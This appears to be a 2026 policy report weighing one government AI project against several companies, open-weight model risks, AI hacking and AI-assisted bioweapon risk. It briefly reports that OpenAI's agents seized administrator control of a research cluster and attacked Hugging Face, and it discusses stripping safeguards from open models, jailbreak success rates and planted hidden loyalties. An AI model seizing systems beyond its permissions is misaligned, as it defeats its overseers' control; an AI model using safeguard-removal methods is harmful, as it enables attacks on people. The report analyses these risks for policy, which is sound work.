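| Measure | One project | Three or four companies | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | No domestic rival, but China may speed up | Any company that slows alone loses ground | Good evidence about companies, conjecture about China |
| Theft | Fewer places to attack, but a bigger prize | A thief can pick the weakest company | Evidence that both kinds leak, conjecture about which leaks more |
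| Abuse by insiders | Few people could try, with no equal to oppose them | More people could try, each with less advantage | Mostly conjecture |
| Detection of abuse | Secrecy laws hide it, and few outsiders are looking | Victims, rivals and outside evaluators may notice | Some evidence, mainly from older technologies |

A single project would give thieves fewer targets than several companies would. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 34%. A single project would have a lower risk than that unless it were more than three times as likely to be robbed as each company. But a thief who robbed it would get the best model in the world, whereas one who robbed the weakest of four companies might get a model that is months behind.

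Governments have lost control of dangerous technology despite keeping it secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency, and other hackers soon used them to attack hospitals and companies around the world. Companies are not much more secure. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents took administrator control of one of its research clusters before staff stopped them.

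The evidence on detection favors companies more clearly. The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under secret court orders from 2006. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed the collection. By contrast, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents and told the public within days. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a hacked company has a strong reason to look for the hacker, while a person under surveillance may never know about it. Companies can be secretive too, but METR could at least publish its conclusions about Anthropic, which it probably couldn't do about a classified project.

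The analogy with nuclear weapons is limited because, unlike AI, the bomb had one use and no mass market. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the analogy is misdirecting AI policy. It is most useful for showing how secret government projects behave. Removing a rival doesn't automatically slow such a project down. The Manhattan Project kept going at full speed after Allied investigators concluded in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

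On balance, several competing companies look somewhat safer than a single government project for the next five years. The government could get much of the benefit of a merger without one, by requiring strong security at every company and making them all stop when one finds something dangerous. Restoring independent rivals after a merger would be much harder. This judgement depends on the government imposing those requirements, and it would weaken if one company got so far ahead that its rivals no longer restrained it.

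### Would a multinational project be different?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by sharing the project among countries. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Only their consortium would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would enforce the ban on everyone else.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. This is slightly at odds with the organisation's earlier doubts about a single Western project, though an international project could have checks that a purely American one would lack. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says most of the work is unfinished and there are no current plans to continue it.

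One objection to a multinational laboratory is that it only moves the concentration of power, because a handful of officials would still control the best model and have no rival. Giving several countries votes would help, since a president who wanted to misuse the model would need foreign governments to agree or fail to notice. How much it would help depends on how the votes are divided. When the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, an American company managed the system and held about 61% of the shares. Other countries gained influence only gradually. An AI project arranged the same way would be close to an American project with foreign investors.

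China would also complicate a single project. If the project excluded China, it would have the same reasons to race or sabotage as before. If the project included China, each side would have to trust the other with the most valuable technology in the world. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

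A more modest design would centralise only pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. One closely watched body would be allowed to do this and nothing else, and private companies would compete to turn its models into products. The restriction would prevent the body from using its position to sell services or lobby politicians, and centralising pre-training would end the race to train ever larger models. But every company would build on the same models, so a secret loyalty planted in them might reach all of the companies' products at once.

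A shared project also needs a data centre, and the host country would control the police, the soldiers and the power supply there. Member states could encrypt the model's weights and each hold part of the key, so that no government could start the model alone, but the chips would still have to decrypt the weights to run it. Partners would need their own inspectors inside the building, and probably a second site in another country, for their votes to count for much in a crisis.

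## How do open-weight models change who can do harm?

Publishing a model's weights gives a very large number of people some of a frontier developer's power to do harm. How much power they get depends mostly on what the model can do when it is released. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, has published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at hacking. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run it, and neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can take it back.

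### What release changes

A company that publishes a model's weights can't later withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It also can't see how people use their copies, so it has no suspicious accounts to investigate or ban.

People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimated that Hugging Face hosted some 7,000 models altered specifically to have no safeguards. Plenty of people want such models for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, so the number is better evidence of how easy safeguards are to remove than of how much harm follows.

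Altered copies of open-weight models are hard to trace. Anyone who modifies a model and passes it on can add a hidden harmful behaviour, and investigators who find it later may be unable to tell who added it. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, and developers can build watermarks into the weights. But Casper and colleagues report that it is still difficult to make watermarks both hard to notice and hard to remove. Comparing weights also requires a copy of the model, and the victim of a scam usually has only the message.

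The lack of central control is also why many honest users want open weights. A hospital, for instance, can run a model on its own computers instead of sending patient records to an outside company.

### Can developers make safeguards permanent?

So far, developers mostly can't stop people from removing the safeguards on open-weight models. Researchers have tried to train finished models to resist tampering or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and they often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But when other researchers attack these defences, according to Casper and colleagues, the best last for several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

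Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards. In one experiment that Casper helped to run, a model trained without text about biological threats resisted tampering about ten times better than models with defences added later. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. However, researchers who tried filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective.

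Filtering training data may be much less useful against hacking than against biological misuse. A developer can remove a field of biology and still have a good programming assistant, but attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as securing it. Even a defence that survived thousands of training steps might not deter anyone for long, because that much fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much bigger it is.

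Developers can at least test a model against hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but British government testers got similar results with earlier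 open models.

More elaborate schemes would keep part of the model on the developer's servers, restrict the model to particular chips, or encrypt it. Attackers might be able to reconstruct the part kept on the servers, and current encryption methods work only on models far smaller than frontier models.

### How far behind are open models?

If safeguards don't last, the public's main protection is the delay before a dangerous ability appears in a model anyone can download. Defenders who have access to the best closed models can use that time to fix their software.

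Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to compare general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, makes similar comparisons.

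| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

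UK AISI had measured a 6-to-10-month lag in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. Barry's longer figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because he used different tests.

Each month of lead also gives closed models a larger advantage than it used to. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets closed models handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open-weight models can. UK AISI found that two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend, so the real difference may be larger.

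### Kimi K3 and the date a capability becomes public

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) captures the initial reaction. A week later, Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry letter in favour of open weights (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

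Some of the excitement about K3 was reasonable. People who compared websites built by different models preferred K3's to those of any closed model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, judged K3 about as intelligent overall as Claude Opus 4.8. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Opus 4.8 had come out only 49 days earlier, so K3 was seven weeks behind on this comparison.

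On harder tests, however, K3 trailed some other models by a wide margin. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models scored close to 90%. Government testers also gave K3 a set of 41 security flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

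In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He thought Moonshot had partly trained it on other models' outputs and that it did better on tests than in practice. His estimate seems more sensible than seven weeks for judging misuse risk, because the tests on which K3 looked best had little to do with dangerous abilities.

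One can predict when an ability will become public by adding the lag for that kind of ability to the date it first appeared in a closed model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could by itself build sophisticated exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of security flaws). In July, adding UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would have predicted an open-weight model with this ability between early August and early November. K3 came out before that window and fell short of this ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within the window, on August 14, with the weights due two weeks later, and Fasano and colleagues judged that it too could build complete exploits by itself.

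GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, came out on July 9. By the same calculation, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because a developer may keep its best model closed, and UK AISI warned that open models might not reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Many people who can download an open-weight model can't run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips even if compressed to half a byte each, so a lone criminal would have to rent or steal the computing power. That obstacle tends not to last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

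### What does one more release add?

A dangerous ability in a new model matters less if criminals can already get it elsewhere. The marginal-risk test therefore measures only how much more harm people would do if a developer released the model than they would do anyway with existing tools and information.

Suppose Moonshot had to apply this test to K3. If it withheld the weights, criminals could still download GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June. UK AISI and CAISI scored K3 at 32% for building exploits and GLM-5.2 at 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

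By this comparison, the marginal risk is real but modest. K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly protected network on its own once someone gets it inside. However, it was tested on a simulated network that had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a possible attack route, so a real network would usually be harder to take over.

The answer changes if the alternative is a closed model. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off the safeguards that are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal who can't get around those on a stronger American model might find K3 more useful. Criminals who can get around them, as the hacker who stole the Mexican data did, would mainly gain privacy by using K3.

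The test depends heavily on the baseline, and James Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a baseline everyone accepts is often hard to establish. A more awkward flaw is that if each developer compares its model with the last one somebody else released, every release can pass while the total danger grows a great deal. Developers should probably also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

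### The harm so far

The most visible harm from open-weight models has been their use to make images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, has observed that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where nobody can moderate them. Casper and colleagues also found that open models are the most common tools for making these images. The open-weight share must therefore be large, though neither observation gives an exact percentage.

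People can misuse closed services too. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tools after users made sexualised pictures of real people, including children. But xAI could change the tools for all users at once, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

It is hard to tell how much AI-assisted fraud relies on open-weight models. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. AI companies can't measure the open-weight share in their misuse reports because they can't see scams that run on downloaded models. Open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but this probably matters little for ordinary scams because an old model can write a convincing message.

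The share of criminal break-ins that involve open-weight models is unknown. The Mexican theft involved closed models, but such cases may be easier to document because the companies that run those models can check their own records. Jason Baker, a security consultant, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, gave way. These discussions are evidence of intent, but not of successful attacks.

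Some criminals avoid paying for hardware by hijacking models that other people run. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet, then uses them to steal passwords and other credentials and to mine cryptocurrency.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

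Releasing a fix for a security flaw can briefly make the flaw more dangerous, because the fix shows a skilled reader where the flaw was while anyone who hasn't installed it is still vulnerable. Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce experts. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working exploits for 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

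Open-weight models can now write working software exploits. Firefox's developers publish some fixes before they ship the update that contains them. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. One result was a website that could steal files from the computer of any visitor using a vulnerable version of Firefox.

Defenders have also used AI successfully. In two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

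Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Software makers didn't expect to remove every flaw, so they mostly tried to make attacks expensive. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla argues that defenders can now "win, decisively". This is plausible for Firefox. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and its makers can search for them with tools at least as good as attackers have, they may eventually find nearly all of them. Open models would give small software projects a cheap way to do the same search.

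Finding a software flaw protects people only once the fix is on their machines. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks getting it there is the hard part. Firefox can update itself on hundreds of millions of computers, but a hospital may have old equipment it can't easily update or switch off. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used. With current models, criminals might need only days to build such an attack.

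Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more optimistic. His company used GLM-5.2 to help contain OpenAI's agents in July, and he says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's example was a technology company whose skilled staff noticed the intrusion quickly. The Mexican agencies, which had at least 20 unfixed flaws between them, are probably closer to the kind of defender Papadatos has in mind.

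The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested the worst predictions. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of a great increase in harm. A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, a criminal with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the website that delivers it.

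Lambert is right that the disaster some people predicted hasn't happened, but the calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been accidentally released in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months and had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A release in April would have given criminals the same tool before defenders had done most of that work. Two months is also a short time to judge by, because victims can take much longer to discover a break-in.

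For the next year or two, attackers probably have the advantage against institutions that are slow to install fixes, even if the makers of major software become much harder to attack. Zhang cites a survey in which experts leaned toward the same view of the short term. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from criminals, and that organisations should prepare.

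## Could AI help a small group cause mass deaths?

Biological weapons are the strongest reason to think that small actors pose the largest near-term risk. A contagious disease keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it, whereas hackers have to get into their victims' networks. AI might make a biological attack much easier, but researchers have tested only some of the steps, with conflicting results.

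### The steps in an attack

An attack is a chain with five links, and the attacker fails if any of them breaks.

1. Intent. Somebody has to want to kill large numbers of people more or less at random, and keep wanting it through months of work.
2. Knowledge. The attacker needs to know what to make and how. AI probably helps most here.
3. Materials. AI can help with planning and paperwork, but the attacker still has to get physical supplies and equipment from somewhere.
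4. Hands-on skill. Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that instructions don't cover. Researchers disagree most about how much AI helps with this.
5. Release. The attacker has to expose people to the disease without being caught first.

Amodei fears that a model could guide an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, as technical support staff help people fix their computers.

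The risk depends on how many links AI eases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with the intent has a 10% chance of getting past each of the other four links, and so succeeds one time in 10,000. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise the chance of success to one in 1,000. If it also raised the chance of managing the laboratory work to 50%, the chance of success would be one in 200. Most attempts would still fail, but each would be 50 times as likely to succeed as before.

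### Tests of knowledge

Models do extremely well on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialties.

A high score doesn't show that a beginner could get the same answers from the model, so Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With access to several leading models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. Nearly 90% of participants said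 the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the study doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people might get more help from the models as they learn to use them better. But the whole study took place on computers, so it didn't test whether any participants could do the work in a laboratory.

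### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far that put novices in a real laboratory. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps scientists take to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

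Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be chance. On individual tasks the AI group mostly did a little better. In growing human cells, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

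The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

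The set-up was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants worked alone for four hours a day, couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. One of the organisers says in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

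### Why the novices failed

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. One core task seemed to confirm this. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials for it, but only 12 of them completed it.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The 29 were probably more capable than average, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. Still, the models had often given bad advice on a problem that needed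 no laboratory skill, and the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Their colleagues at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic techniques. The trial supports part of this argument, since well over half of the novices learned to grow cells. But about 94% failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with most practical obstacles removed, so learning basic techniques evidently doesn't lead quickly to a working process.

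The trial is also out of date. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones so closely that anyone can now download models generally better than those the participants used. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of current models. The organiser who wrote GovAI's essay wants such a trial every six months, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, rather than money.

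### What developers have found

Anthropic's own estimate is more alarming. According to Amodei, the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, so Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including a filter that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. In January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology through the entire process of making such a weapon.

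This is hard to compare with the laboratory trial. A tripling lies outside the plausible range that Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task, but Anthropic's published trials were very small and mainly tested how well people could plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had about 8 to 10 participants. Tripling is also a relative increase, so if a novice's chance of success was one in a million, it would rise to only three in a million.

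Companies also can't publish the details of such tests without helping the people they are worried about, so outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' reports. A developer might exaggerate the danger to make its models look powerful, or play it down to justify a release. Anthropic's conclusion did at least cost it money, since the filters account for close to 5% of the computing cost of running some of its models.

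Another developer, Reflection, has tried to measure marginal risk directly. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam, before its launch, or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The comparison is sensible, but the trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant.

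All of these studies tested novices, but *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more and will come sooner. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills and often a laboratory, so a model only has to fill gaps in knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, similarly suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields.

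Some experts are already asking models for help with risky work. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of scientists using Claude for research that worried the company. Scientists can have good reasons to study dangerous organisms, so we can infer little about anyone's intentions from these cases. If experts are the main danger, the poor performance of undergraduates in 2025 is less reassuring than it looks. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and experts usually have more to lose.

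### What forecasters expect

No trial can measure the chance of an actual epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters, who estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

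The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the experts' median estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

If the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, that would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The true figure could be much larger, because 100,000 deaths is the minimum. Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models is much higher, mainly because he assumes a pandemic like COVID.

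A later survey suggests that the jump to 1.5% was too large. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about Active Site's trial. Models were already outscoring most virologists on troubleshooting questions by then, but the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and the earlier one specified more than one AI ability. Still, AI's test scores seem to have raised people's estimates less than the first group expected.

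The respondents had also overestimated how well people using AI would do in the laboratory. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate and superforecasters' were the most accurate. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

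Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. They agreed more about what would change their minds. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A new laboratory trial would therefore be very useful for ranking this risk.

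### The record of past attacks

Terrorists and other small groups have killed very few people with biological weapons. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone. It then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked in a government biodefence laboratory, had sent them.

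Amodei points out that neither Aum's sarin nor the anthrax was contagious, and he thinks contagious agents were beyond the attackers' ability. As far as anyone knows, no small group has deliberately started a large epidemic.

That record is compatible with both of the experts' figures, although it makes a yearly risk of 10% very hard to believe. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic had been 0.3%, there would have been an 86% chance of going 50 years without one. If it had been 1.5%, the chance would still have been 47%.

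The record of past attacks could understate the danger, because the attackers had no AI and much less access to synthetic DNA. It could also overstate the danger, because it counts food poisoning and anthrax letters, and groups that can manage those are still a long way from starting a pandemic. Aum may have failed because it lacked advice that a good model could now provide, or because of the practical difficulties that also stopped most of Active Site's novices. In the deadliest case, the attacker was an expert with access to a government laboratory, which fits the view that experts are the people to watch.

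### Would anyone try?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that few people would want to carry out a biological attack. It might well infect the attacker, and it would kill indiscriminately. It also doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it would take months of patience, which most of them probably lack. He would even bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible.

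He still thinks it would be reckless to rely on this. Some terrorists plan for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did, and only one group with access to a model has to succeed. He is right about the stakes, but the number of attempts still matters. At the invented odds of one in 200, one serious attempt every decade would lead to a success about every 2,000 years on average, while ten attempts a year would lead to one every 20 years. We have very little idea which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many people have given up on causing mass deaths only because it was too difficult. Scott Alexander's hope that a smaller disaster would come first depends on the same unknown.

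Better defences are another reason to doubt that AI could help a small group cause mass deaths. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. Models might spot outbreaks earlier and help design vaccines and treatments. Masks and cleaner indoor air would also protect people against many airborne diseases, even before anyone had identified them.

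Designing a vaccine is already quick. Scientists published the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but American and European regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and many countries then waited months longer for supplies. AI may shorten some of these steps, but it can't install air filters in every school or build a stockpile of masks. For the next few years, defences will probably improve more slowly than AI models do. They could still prevent many deaths, and they are worth having even without a terrorist attack because they would also help in natural pandemics.

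### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker who gets the necessary knowledge from a good enough AI model still has to get materials from someone. Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. In gene-synthesis screening, the company compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins and checks who the customer is. This works no matter which AI model the customer used, so it offers some protection even against people who have removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

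Screening of orders for genetic material has worked badly so far. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. American screening was largely voluntary for years. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it from software that companies developed in the mid-2000s to non-binding government guidance in 2010. The Biden administration tied screening to federal research funding in 2024, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days.

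The replacement took much longer, and in the meantime the industry used an open letter of June 3, 2026, to ask for a law requiring screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Signing was easy for the AI companies because other firms bear the cost of screening. The DNA companies' support is more telling. Those that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would end that disadvantage.

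On November 5, 2026, the White House issued its new DNA screening policy, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New machines that make DNA in a laboratory must block any job the software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

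The main gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker presumably wouldn't have a federal grant either, so the rule protects against one only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will but thinks some of the policy's wording leaves room for evasion, according to 王 (2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part.

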